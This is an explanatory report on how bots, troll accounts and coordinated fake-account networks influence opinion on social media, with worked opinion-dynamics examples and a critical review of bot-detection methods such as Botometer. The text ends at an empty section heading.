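# How bots and coordinated fake accounts influence opinion, and whether their influence differs in kind from that of ordinary users

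## Inauthentic accounts, ordinary users and models of opinion

Social media users form some of their opinions from what other accounts post. Many of those accounts belong to native users, real people who use an account as themselves and can be influenced by others in turn. Others are inauthentic accounts, which misrepresent who is behind them or why. Governments, companies and private individuals run them, some by hand and some with software. Researchers in computer science, political science and physics have studied how inauthentic accounts affect opinion and whether they do so in the same way ordinary users do.

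One of the best-documented campaigns was run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg that set out to influence American politics around the 2016 presidential election. Robert Mueller, the U.S. special counsel who investigated Russian interference, reported in 2019 that IRA employees ran accounts in the names of fictitious American people and groups, including anti-immigration campaigners, Tea Party activists and Black Lives Matter protesters. One Twitter account, @TEN_GOP, claimed a connection with the Tennessee Republican Party. The IRA also used a network of automated Twitter accounts to amplify posts. It assigned employees the opinions they were to express. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* includes the account of a former employee, Ludmila Savchuk, who received a daily list of views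 to spread. This evidence does not establish whether the campaign changed anyone's attitudes or vote.

### Kinds of account

Journalists wrote about "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" as though they were the same. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, traced part of the confusion to the word "bot", which programmers have applied since the 1990s to search-engine crawlers, chat programs, hijacked computers and automated social media accounts. Because of this confusion, scholars writing about social media sometimes cite estimates from security and hosting companies that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, although most of those bots are crawlers and similar programs that never interact with people.

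Here a bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. Some researchers also require a social bot to imitate a person, but this definition does not, because a bot may disclose that it is automated or hide it. No one has settled how much automation makes a person's account a bot. Gorwa and Guilbeault mention people who schedule their tweets and news organisations such as the BBC, whose accounts post automatically under occasional human supervision. The word is also sometimes misapplied to accounts run by hand, such as those the experimenter operated in Munger's 2017 online experiment.

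Here, a troll account means an inauthentic account that a person runs for an organised campaign. The everyday meaning is looser. Mueller's team used "troll" for internet users who post inflammatory or disruptive material, and added that the trolls it was investigating were paid operatives. Many people post inflammatory material unpaid and under their own names, but their accounts are not troll accounts by the definition used here.

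Researchers use "sockpuppet" in two senses. Gorwa and Guilbeault use it for any fake identity under manual control. Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, use it for each account of a person who controls at least two, whether or not that person deceives anyone. They searched nine discussion communities, including the comment sections of CNN, Breitbart and a music site, and found 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, mostly pairs. Some owners pretended to be separate people, while others gave their accounts similar names and didn't hide the connection, so a sockpuppet in this second sense is inauthentic only if its owner hides the link. In 30% of pairs one account supported the other in arguments, and in 10% one attacked the other.

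According to leaked IRA documents, each employee had to maintain six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts. These accounts were sockpuppets under either definition, and they were also troll accounts. The person or organisation that directs a set of inauthentic accounts is their controller. At the IRA, the controller was the company's management, not the employees who ran the accounts.

### Coordination

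Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, describe coordinated behaviour as unexpected, suspicious or exceptional similarity between users. The accounts involved may be genuine or fake. Researchers often measure this similarity by counting how many of the same posts two accounts have reposted.

Treating similar posting as coordination misses some accounts that work together and includes others that don't. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) draw on a 1988 definition, from before social media, under which coordination is the extra work that connected actors take on when they pursue goals together. Similar posting is at best a sign of that work, and a careful campaign can leave little similarity to find by giving its accounts different tasks. Di Marco,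 Cinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that users who have never been in touch converge on the same meme or hashtag all the time, and so look coordinated. How researchers label accounts, and the mistakes they make, therefore affect nearly every result on the subject.

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) introduced the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour in July 2018 while taking action against the IRA. It first defined the term as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In October 2019 it added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) also states that the company acts on how accounts behave, not on who is behind them or what they post, so an operation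 can be prohibited even if what it posts is true.

Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines inauthentic behaviour as deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same person or people. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a particularly sophisticated form in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. Meta has since dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. This report keeps the core of the definition, which is accounts working together in an operation where fake accounts are central.

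An account can be automated, deceptive or coordinated without being either of the other two. A chatbot that takes restaurant bookings and identifies itself as a chatbot is automated but not deceptive. The IRA persona @jenn_abrams, which posed as a Trump supporter from Virginia, was deceptive but run by people. Fans who organise to push a singer's new single up the trending list are coordinated, but they may all be real fans. Studies cited by Cinelli and colleagues found little or no correlation between accounts' levels of coordination and automation.

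| Example | Does software run it? | Does it misrepresent who runs it or why? | Does it act together with other accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking chatbot that identifies itself | Yes | No | No |
| IRA persona such as @jenn_abrams | No | Yes | Yes |
| Account in the IRA's automated network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fan in an organised hashtag campaign | No | No | Yes |
| One person's single fake profile | No | Yes | No |
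| Supporter who lends a real profile to campaign software | In part | Depends on what followers know | Yes |

The last row describes a real case from the British general election of 2017, when some people volunteered to let software send political messages from their own profiles. The names and faces were real, and the owners agreed with the messages. Whether this deceived anyone depends on what the recipients believed about who was writing to them.

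Platforms also found that deception was a poor guide to harm. In 2021 Facebook added a category, coordinated social harm, for networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break its rules and cause harm.

### Peer influence

Peer influence is the change in one native user's opinion or behaviour that another native user causes. Suppose that Ana's support for a new tram line is 0.4 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Her friend Ben posts in favour of the line, and a week later her support is 0.5. In the same week she read a favourable cost estimate, which would have raised her support to 0.45 even if Ben had not posted. Ben's influence on her is therefore 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, half of the observed change. Researchers cannot observe what Ana's support would have been without Ben's post, so they have to estimate it.

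Two other processes produce the same pattern of friends who agree. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. Ana and Ben may be friends because they both cycle to work and hate traffic, in which case they would have agreed about trams without discussing them. Checking who changed first is of limited help, since people with similar tastes often change their views in the same direction independently, one a little later than the other. The other process is that people react to the same news. If everybody in town hears the cost estimate on Monday, opinions across the town move together on Tuesday, and a researcher who sees only the posts may mistake this for contagion.

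Both problems are severe when the source is an inauthentic account. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that IRA operatives spent months building up followers among Americans who already sympathised with the personas. A follower who repeated a view posted by @TEN_GOP may have held it for years. The daily instructions Savchuk received followed the latest news, so the IRA's themes rose and fell with what ordinary users were discussing anyway.

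An experiment is the best way to isolate the effect of Ben's post. If a researcher randomly chooses who sees it, those who see it and those who don't will on average have the same tastes and read the same news, so any lasting difference between the groups comes from the post. Without random assignment, researchers have to adjust for differences in tastes and news consumption, and they can adjust only for what they have measured. The same comparison works for a troll account or a bot. Researchers ask what the native user would have thought if the account had posted nothing.

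### Three models of opinion

Observational studies and experiments cover particular people over limited periods, so researchers use mathematical models to explore what happens when thousands of people influence one another for months. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews this field, which studies how the opinions of individuals and groups change over time. A model consists of agents, which represent people, and an update rule, which determines each agent's next opinion from the agents' current ones. The opinion of agent *i* at time *t*, written xᵢ(t), may be a yes or no, a point on a survey scale, or any number between 0 and 1.

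For example, four agents might have opinions on the tram line of 0.4 (Ana), 0.3 (Ben), 0.55 (Cleo) and 0.9 (Dev). Ana sees the posts of the other three.

**DeGroot averaging**, after the statistician Morris DeGroot, makes each new opinion a weighted average of current ones:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

The number wᵢⱼ is an influence weight, the share of agent *i*'s next opinion that comes from agent *j*. The weights are never negative, and for each agent they add up to 1. If Ana gives equal weight to herself and the other three, her next opinion is

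(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.55 + 0.9) / 4 ≈ 0.54.

When a chain of positive weights leads from every agent to every other, and at least one agent keeps some weight on its own opinion, repeated averaging brings the whole group to a single opinion. The agents do not influence that opinion equally. For example, if two agents start at 0 and 1, and the first gives the second a weight of 0.5 while the second gives the first only 0.25, they converge on 2/3. This is closer to the second agent's starting opinion because the second agent gives the other less weight.

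**The voter model** deals with yes-or-no opinions. At each step chance picks one agent, and that agent copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Count everyone above 0.5 as a yes. Two of Ana's three neighbours, Cleo and Dev, are then in favour, so if chance picks Ana she ends up in favour with probability

2 / 3 ≈ 0.67.

Under this rule, any finite connected group eventually agrees, but the opinion it settles on is random. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, the probability that the group settles on "yes" equals the share of agents who held that opinion at the start, so 30 supporters among 100 agents give "yes" a 30% chance.

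**Bounded confidence** adds a limit to averaging. Agents take account only of opinions within some distance ε of their own. With ε = 0.2, Ana considers Ben and Cleo and ignores Dev, who is 0.5 away:

(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.55) / 3 ≈ 0.42.

In another version, agents meet in pairs, and each moves part of the way towards the other if their opinions are close enough. Under either version, a group can split into clusters that no longer affect one another. Neither of the other two rules allows this in a connected group.

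How much the same strident account can do depends on the choice of rule. Without Dev, the DeGroot average for Ana would be 0.42, so his presence moves her by 0.12. In the voter model, he raises the probability that she ends up in favour from 1/2 to 2/3. Under bounded confidence, he has no effect on her, at least until somebody else draws her closer to him.

### Assumptions about the agents

In their basic forms, the three models treat agents alike in ways that suit a group of neighbours better than a campaign. For example, every agent can be influenced, so Dev affects other people's opinions and they affect his. Modellers can extend the basic rules by making chosen agents immune to influence. They call these stubborn agents or zealots.

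Each agent also counts as a separate source. Suppose that Dev opens two more accounts and posts 0.9 from all three. With equal weights, the DeGroot rule now moves Ana's opinion to (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.55 + 3 × 0.9) / 6 ≈ 0.66, and in the voter model four of her five neighbours are in favour. The rules do not represent the fact that three of the opinions come from one person, and Ana has no way to discount them.

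Finally, agents in the model do not pursue a plan. An agent's position is its opinion, and it shows that opinion to everyone at every step. It cannot choose 0.9 just to pull Ana as far as possible, or keep quiet about trams until she trusts it. IRA employees were paid to do that sort of thing. One of them described writing ordinary posts about cakes and favourite music, with an occasional political post. John Kelly, a network analyst who advised the Senate committee, found left-wing and right-wing American personas run from a single computer, and no single value of x can describe the opinions of both.

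Ordinary users do not always fit these assumptions either. A lifelong partisan may never change their mind, and a party volunteer posts according to a plan. People who aren't professionals also use extra accounts. Kumar and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which someone used a second account to praise their own blog, thanked themselves for the compliment, and was caught by the next commenter.

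## What would make an account's influence different in kind

Since ordinary users also break the assumptions of the basic models, an inauthentic account that breaks them may be no more than an unusual user. The argument that its influence is different in kind has four steps:

1. Models of peer influence assume agents who can be moved, who count as separate sources, who are who they seem and who have no joint plan.
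2. Inauthentic accounts do not meet these assumptions.
3. A model gives wrong answers about accounts that do not meet its assumptions.
4. Researchers therefore have to treat the influence of inauthentic accounts separately.

Reviews of the field support much of step 1. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) covers models in which influence runs both ways and leaves out models of contagion, in which a carrier can infect a contact but the contact cannot cure the carrier. *A Survey on Nonstrategic Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Grabisch and Rusinowska, 2020) describes models whose agents do not try to achieve any goal by influencing others. The basic models also have no variable for who an agent claims to be, so a false claim makes no difference in them. But step 1 is true only of the simplest models, since Grabisch and Rusinowska list stubbornness among the ways an ordinary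 agent may behave.

Step 3 is weaker, because a broken assumption may hardly affect the result, or a modeller may be able to repair the model by changing a number. This suggests testing whether a modeller can reproduce what an account does by giving an extreme value to something that native users also have. If so, the account differs from them in degree, but if the modeller has to add something that no native user has, it differs in kind.

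### Five candidate differences

An inauthentic account may post a position that does not depend on the opinions of the people it addresses and changes only when its controller changes it. In DeGroot averaging, such an account gives its own opinion a weight of 1, and a very stubborn ordinary user gives theirs a weight close to 1. Suppose that only Ana (0.4) and Dev (0.9) are involved, and Ana divides her weight equally between her own opinion and Dev's. If Dev never moves, she ends up at 0.9. If he gives her opinion a weight of 0.01, they both end up at 0.89. In the model, this is a difference of degree. The reasons for not moving do differ, because Dev has heard the arguments and rejected them, whereas an Internet Research Agency employee who had been persuaded by a reader would still have had to post the assigned view.

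Shared control, where one controller decides what several accounts post, is a better candidate for a difference in kind than a fixed position is. Ordinary users also repeat one another. Ben and Cleo may read the same newspaper, and party members follow a party line. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) treats coordination as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 1, and criticises methods that need an arbitrary cut-off. Controlled accounts would lie near the top of this scale, differing from other accounts only in degree. However, the scale describes what accounts have done, while shared control also determines what they will do next. Cleo can change her mind about trams and stop posting, whatever Ben thinks, but a troll account cannot leave the campaign. Readers who do not know that the accounts share a controller also count one source several times.

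A false identity matters because Ana decides how much weight to give a post by who she thinks wrote it. If she would give a neighbour a weight of 0.25 and an employee of a foreign company 0.05, an employee who poses as a neighbour gains 0.20. If she does not care who is writing, the employee gains nothing by posing. Native users also lie about their age, job or expertise, and some have good reasons to hide who they are. Mannocci and colleagues mention participants in the Arab Spring who concealed their identities to avoid government surveillance. Most of these cases differ from a troll account in degree. Unlike @jenn_abrams, though, an embellished profile usually belongs to a person who holds the views it expresses.

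A controller can also choose whom an account addresses, when, and with what position, to move opinion toward a target. Ordinary users often plan too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who calls it routine for political campaigns to enlist supporters in coordinated social media efforts. The differences researchers have measured look like differences of degree. Cinelli and colleagues found that coordinated accounts tweeting about the 2019 British general election reposted sooner than others and drew in slightly more users, though the coordinated accounts may have been genuine.

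Finally, an account can influence Ana even if she reads nothing it wrote. Its likes and reposts raise the totals she sees and may lead the platform to show a post to more people. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) describes how bots, sockpuppets and troll networks distort perceptions of consensus in this way. Every native user's like has the same mechanical effect, but Ana takes 40 likes to mean 40 people. If one controller supplied 30 of them, only 11 people were involved. Her error comes from shared control and false identity, so the effect on counts is one way those two properties influence her and hardly a separate difference.

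### Hard cases

Each of the following cases has some of the five properties and lacks others.

| Case | Does not update | Shares a controller | False identity | Placed and timed for an aim | Acts on counts and feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong partisan | Almost | No | No | Seldom | As one user |
| Newspaper | On some issues | Yes, openly | No | Often | Yes |
| Undisclosed paid influencer | On the paid topic | In part | About why, not who | Yes | Yes |
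| Activist group posting in unison | Members can change their minds | No, but has a joint plan | No | Yes | One person per account |
| Declared bot | Depends on the program | Often | No | Depends on the program | Yes |
| Hijacked account | While the hijacker has it | Often | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Partisans and newspapers also hold fixed positions, which is a reason to doubt that a fixed position makes an account's influence different in kind. Modellers represent bots and the press in the same way. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) has bots that influence people and that people cannot influence, and *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (2026) has two media outlets with opinions that never change. In *From graphons to real-world networks* (2026), the media also steer agents towards a target. A newspaper can therefore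 have a fixed line, a single editor and an aim. It differs from a troll network in that its readers know they are reading one newspaper, and do not mistake ten of its articles for the views of ten neighbours. The equations do not represent what readers know, so they leave out this difference.

An influencer who takes money to praise a candidate without disclosing it is a real person posting under her own name. Her followers are wrong only about why she is posting. That makes her account inauthentic by the definition used here, at least for those posts, and TikTok's rules on covert influence operations also mention accounts that covertly promote political candidates. But her client has limited control over her, since she can turn down the next contract.

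Activists who post the same message at the same time have a joint plan, but no one controls them and anyone can drop out. Ordinary users like these can still mislead people by distorting a count. In June 2020 many teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancelled, which inflated the expected attendance and left an embarrassing number of empty seats. Mannocci and colleagues report that Facebook's head of security would not have acted against this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers did not use fake accounts or try to mislead Facebook's users.

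A declared bot may post one fixed message for years, but nobody who reads its profile mistakes it for a neighbour.

A hijacked account keeps its real name, photograph and friends, but somebody else writes the posts. Followers still give those posts the weight that the owner earned. *Beyond Content* (2026), on identifying the actors in information operations, assigns compromised accounts to a parallel literature in computer security. In the study of influence, they belong with inauthentic accounts from the moment the hijacker takes over, even though the profile is unchanged. Whether an account is native therefore depends on who controls it at the time.

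### Replacing the account and disclosing its controller

Two comparisons could show which of these properties matter. In the replacement comparison, a native user takes the place of the inauthentic account and posts the same words to the same people. The substitute has to be what the account pretended to be, which for @jenn_abrams means a real Trump supporter from Virginia. Otherwise readers might react to the new profile rather than to the change in who controls the account.

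But if the profile and the words are identical, readers see the same thing, so their opinions have to change by the same amount. A more informative test fixes only the opening posts and lets the substitute, a real supporter, carry on freely. She may then concede a point, lose interest or quarrel with her allies. If readers' opinions still end up in the same place, the account influenced them as a native user with that profile would have. If they do not, the controller's persistence or planning made a difference. An unchanged outcome would not show that the campaign was harmless, because the controller chose the substitute's opening words and audience, and perhaps no native user would have chosen them.

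The comparison can also cover a whole network. If 30 real people replace 30 controlled accounts and post the same things, Ana's opinion may move just as far, but she is now right to think that 30 people agree.

Something like this replacement happens without a researcher arranging it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook has seen real people unwittingly post memes created by influence operations. A researcher could compare reactions to the same meme from both kinds of account, but the real person's friends and the troll account's followers are different audiences. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, sent Reddit users the same awards and messages from either an apparent person or a declared bot. Declaring the bot changes what recipients know as well as who appears to be writing.

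The disclosure comparison keeps the account and its posts the same but tells readers who runs it. If the account's influence falls, readers had been giving weight to the false identity. If its influence doesn't change, readers either don't care who is writing or didn't notice the disclosure.

*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* reports an October 2020 experiment with 1,483 American adults. Participants saw a meme based on real disinformation, styled as a post on Facebook or Twitter, whichever they preferred. Democrats saw one about voter suppression and Republicans saw one about voter fraud. They were randomly assigned to see the post with no alert, with an alert that it came from a foreign government account, or with an alert that named the Russian government. Among Twitter users, the Russian alert reduced the probability of calling the claim true by 23.2% for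 Democrats and 8.3% for Republicans. Among Facebook users, it reduced that probability by 18.6% for Democrats and had no significant effect for Republicans. Neither alert made Facebook users of either party less willing to like or share the post.

So the source mattered for many participants. The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from learning who was behind the post, because each alert also carried a conspicuous warning symbol and no participant saw a similar label with a harmless message. Participants also judged a single post in a survey, from an account they had no history with.

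How visibly a source is labeled makes a large difference. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) tested labels on videos from RT, which is openly a Russian state channel. The labels reduced the effect of election misinformation only when they were too prominent to miss.

A much larger disclosure took place in November 2025, when X (formerly Twitter) began to show the country or region from which each account appears to operate. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States, half of which X placed elsewhere. Compared with the other half, the accounts placed elsewhere posted 13.1% less over the next fourteen weeks, but their average reposts and replies per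 post did not detectably change (−1.2%, 95% confidence interval −6.7% to +4.6%).

This does not show that Americans are indifferent to foreigners who pose as Americans. X displays the location on the profile page and not beside each post, so many readers will never have seen it. Reposts and replies are also a poor measure of opinion, and knowing an account's location is less informative than knowing who controls it. Some owners may have moved abroad, and as a group the mismatched accounts stood out more for scams and cryptocurrency than for any political leaning.

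The people running the accounts evidently did notice the disclosure. Activity fell by 29.2% among accounts in Africa and 24.4% among those in Asia, where Chuai and colleagues consider genuine relocation less likely. It did not detectably fall among accounts in Europe. Replies to users in the United States fell by 10.3%, with no significant change in replies to others. Disclosure can therefore change what an account does as well as how readers respond to it. Total engagement fell by 14.2%, mainly because there were fewer posts, but a researcher who looked only at that figure might conclude that readers had turned away.

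### The dispute over kind and degree

The most serious objection to a difference in kind is that every property on the list also occurs among ordinary users. Partisans don't update their beliefs, couples and parties speak with one voice, people lie about themselves, volunteers plan, and everyone's likes count. *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021), for example, adds a bot to a well-known model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which agents copy beliefs from neighbours who already resemble them. Keijzer and Mäs modelled the bot as an agent with fixed beliefs and left every assumption unrelated to it unchanged. They note that earlier modellers had represented charismatic leaders and extremists in much the same way.

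The objection has two weaknesses. First, the model can represent a bot and a charismatic leader in the same way, but it leaves out who controls an account and what readers know about it, so the two may still differ in those respects. Second, the objection considers the properties one at a time. Even if each property can be found in some ordinary user, there may be no ordinary user who has them all.

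Defenders of a difference in kind can reply that ordinary users have no equivalent to a set of accounts secretly controlled together. When Dev posted from three accounts, Ana's next opinion rose from 0.54 to 0.66. If she had known that all three were his, she could have counted him once and stayed at 0.54. She would also have stayed there if he had replaced his own account with a single fake one and she had given it the same weight. The extra 0.12 therefore requires both several accounts and concealment. Facebook's policy fits this view because it treats the whole operation as the unit. When the company finds a domestic campaign built around fake accounts, it also removes the authentic accounts directly involved.

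Some philosophers also hold that concealment changes the nature of influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Once people learn that someone is trying to influence them, they can take it into account, as they do with open persuasion. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, disagrees. He cites a man who manipulates a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, by openly tempting her to drink so that she will lose a promotion. He also argues that unnoticed influence is not always manipulative, since a patient may be unaware of what a nurse is doing during an operation. Klenk's examples show that concealment does not distinguish manipulation from other influence. They are less of a problem for the claim about fake accounts, which depends on readers miscounting and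 misjudging their sources and can be true whether or not the result counts as manipulation.

Dev is the harder problem for the reply, because he is an ordinary resident with strong views on trams and he has the whole combination. So did many of the people whose sockpuppets Kumar and colleagues found. The difference between a commenter with two accounts and an agency with thousands is one of degree. One could answer that Dev's extra accounts are not native, because a native user is someone using an account as themselves, but that makes the reply true by definition.

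The remaining, narrower claim is that accounts have a different kind of influence when one person or organization secretly controls several of them, even if the controller is a private individual. Ana may respond to each post by the same rule whether or not the accounts share a hidden controller. A modeller can therefore keep that rule, but has to add who controls which accounts and how much of that Ana knows.

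## How researchers label accounts, and what wrong labels do

Outsiders can seldom see who controls an account, so researchers have to infer which accounts are inauthentic before they can compare them with ordinary users. Most get their labels from a program that scores accounts one at a time, a search for accounts that act alike, or a list of accounts a platform has removed.

### Scoring accounts one at a time

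The best-known scoring program is Botometer, which a group at Indiana University released in 2014 as BotOrNot. It uses more than a thousand features of a Twitter account, including its age, how often it tweets and the parts of speech it uses, to measure how closely it resembles known social bots (Davis, Varol and colleagues, *BotOrNot*, 2016). By 2019, the developers had trained the program on about 57,000 accounts labeled as bots and 31,000 labeled as humans. It gives each new account a score from 0 to 1, which its website shows on a scale from 0 to 5. Later versions add a "complete automation probability", which adjusts the score on the assumption that 15% of accounts are bots.

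A high score means that an account resembles the bots in the training data. It does not show who controls the account or whether it deceives anyone. A harmless declared bot can score higher than a troll account that a person runs by hand.

To count bots, researchers also need a threshold score above which they call an account a bot. The most common choice is 0.5, but a study of German parties' followers used 0.76, and Pew Research Center used 0.43 in a study of links on Twitter. Pew's researchers classified some of the accounts by hand and chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors.

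Even a fairly accurate classifier can mislabel many people when bots are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a classifier catches 80% of the bots (its sensitivity) but wrongly labels 10% of the people as bots (its false-positive rate). It labels 80 bots and 90 people as bots. Those 170 accounts are 17% of the total, and only 47% of them are bots.

The usual measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare bots are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites an AUC of 0.99 for Botometer's fourth version under test conditions.

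In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested the third version of Botometer on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were easy cases, such as national politicians and self-declared bots, and the others came from a set that Botometer's developers had used to train it. They collected scores every day for three months and resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots. At the 0.76 threshold, the program missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it labelled as bots belonged to people. That share rose to 76% when the people in the sample were German politicians. Over the three months, 27% of the bots in one set scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others.

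Botometer's developers answered that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above the threshold and found only one who had, a member of parliament whose Facebook posts went automatically to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

### The dispute over Botometer

Politicians are unusual users, so Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined the kind of accounts researchers study in practice. They repeated the study of German parties' followers, which had classed 9.9% of them as bots in 2017. Using the same threshold, they got 51.8% in 2019. They then checked by hand 109 of the 270,572 accounts labelled as bots and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once.

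They also obtained the list of accounts that another team had labelled as bots in a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 121 accounts they could check, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. Many of these people were doctors or researchers posting under their own names. The other five were partly or wholly automated, but none spread criticism of vaccines.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", and that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero. Their samples are too small to support such a strong conclusion. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is statistically compatible with a bot rate of up to about 3%, or several thousand accounts. A bot that imitates a person well could also pass a manual check.

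Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), a team that includes two of Botometer's developers, replied to these and other critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They objected that Gallwitz and Kreil judged a whole field by one tool, drew some of their evidence from public figures, and counted partly automated accounts as human although many detectors count them as bots.

The objection about definitions applies to a few accounts, such as a local party branch that cross-posted from Facebook. But it doesn't explain the 116 vaccine accounts, which showed no automation and were not a selection of public figures. The third objection is stronger, because many detectors look at groups of accounts and work quite differently from Botometer.

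Cresci and colleagues agree that classifiers often fail on kinds of accounts they were not trained on. They advise researchers to have several people independently label a sample by hand, following published rules. They also prefer a continuous score to a yes-or-no label. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against using the distribution of scores to estimate how common bots are, because that distribution can differ between data sets with the same share of bots. Checking by hand has its own bias. Gallwitz and Kreil cite an experiment in which people were more likely to call an account a bot if they disagreed with its politics.

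### Two protests with about half the accounts labelled as bots

Researchers sometimes label about half of the accounts they study as bots. In *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) labelled 48% of 93,499 accounts as bots in the Twitter discussion of Extinction Rebellion's 2019 climate protests. They combined Botometer, at a complete automation probability of 0.65 or more, with their own classifiers. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) used thresholds from 0.65 to 0.75 and labelled between 42% and 55% of accounts at the core of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests as bots.

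What such figures say about the true share depends on the error rates. If a classifier has sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, and labels a share *L* of accounts as bots, the true share is

p = (L − f) / (s − f).

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the 48% of protest accounts labelled as bots would correspond to a true share of 54%. With a false-positive rate of 30% the true share would be 36%, and with 40% it would be 20%. Gallwitz and Kreil found that in April 2018 Botometer labelled 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. If the false-positive rate for the protest accounts were also 47%, only 3% of them would be bots. The Congress figure comes from an earlier version and a different threshold, so it can't serve as an estimate for the protest accounts, but it shows how little we can conclude from the 48% without a false-positive rate for those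 particular accounts.

When the threshold rises by 0.10, the share of accounts labelled as bots in the Black Lives Matter data falls from 55% to 42%. About 12,000 of the 92,078 accounts lose the label, nearly a quarter of the labelled bots, although Li and colleagues describe the share as insensitive to the threshold. In both studies the team repeated its analyses at several thresholds, which shows whether a result depends on the exact cut-off. But high-scoring accounts can also be human. The 109 German accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected had scores from 3.9 to 4.9 out of 5.

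### Finding accounts that act alike

Searching for coordinated behaviour avoids the question of automation. Di Marco and colleagues describe a common procedure, which an earlier team had applied to tweets about the 2019 British general election:

1. Select the accounts that spread the most content.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, for example by comparing what they reposted. One measure, cosine similarity, divides the number of reposts two accounts share by the square root of the product of their totals. If one account reposted 16 posts, another reposted 25, and 10 were the same, their similarity is 10 / √(16 × 25) = 0.5.
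3. Build a network in which the link between two accounts is as strong as their similarity.
4. Remove the weak links.
5. Look for clusters of closely linked accounts.

Researchers who later studied the same tweets treated accounts as coordinated if they were connected by a similarity score in the top 1%. Such a cut-off labels some accounts as coordinated in almost any data set, even one without a campaign. Di Marco and colleagues stress that they cannot tell from the election data whether the accounts were authentic. Comparing coordinated accounts with the rest may therefore mean comparing organised party supporters with unorganised ones. The first step also leaves out campaign accounts that post little.

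There is still good reason to expect campaigns to show up in this way. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examines campaigns that pose as grassroots movements, in many countries and periods, and reports very similar patterns in all of them. It explains that the people running the accounts are working for someone else's cause, so they have little reason to invent distinctive personas or vary their behaviour, and their controllers seldom have the resources to supervise them closely. A controller with more money, or with software that varies the posts with little effort, might leave a fainter pattern.

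### Lists of removed accounts

Platforms can draw on log-in records and other private data, so their lists of removed accounts come closest to identifying which accounts share a controller. Di Marco and colleagues use a public collection of state-backed campaigns that one platform removed. The collection includes the accounts' posting histories and, for each campaign, a control group of users who posted the same hashtags at about the same time. Because the controls were discussing the campaign's topics, they may not resemble users in general.

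A list of campaign accounts is better evidence about the accounts on it than about those left off. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023) raises the possibility that the control accounts include undetected campaign accounts. It also reports that existing detectors do worse on campaigns that are new to them.

Researchers can study only the campaigns that someone has noticed. *Just the tip of the iceberg?* (Milzner, Thiele and Gong, 2025) reviewed 83 studies, all of which share this limit. The studies may underestimate what a skilful campaign can do if clumsy ones are easier to catch, or overestimate what campaigns can do if large and successful ones attract more investigation.

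### When errors shrink a difference and when they create one

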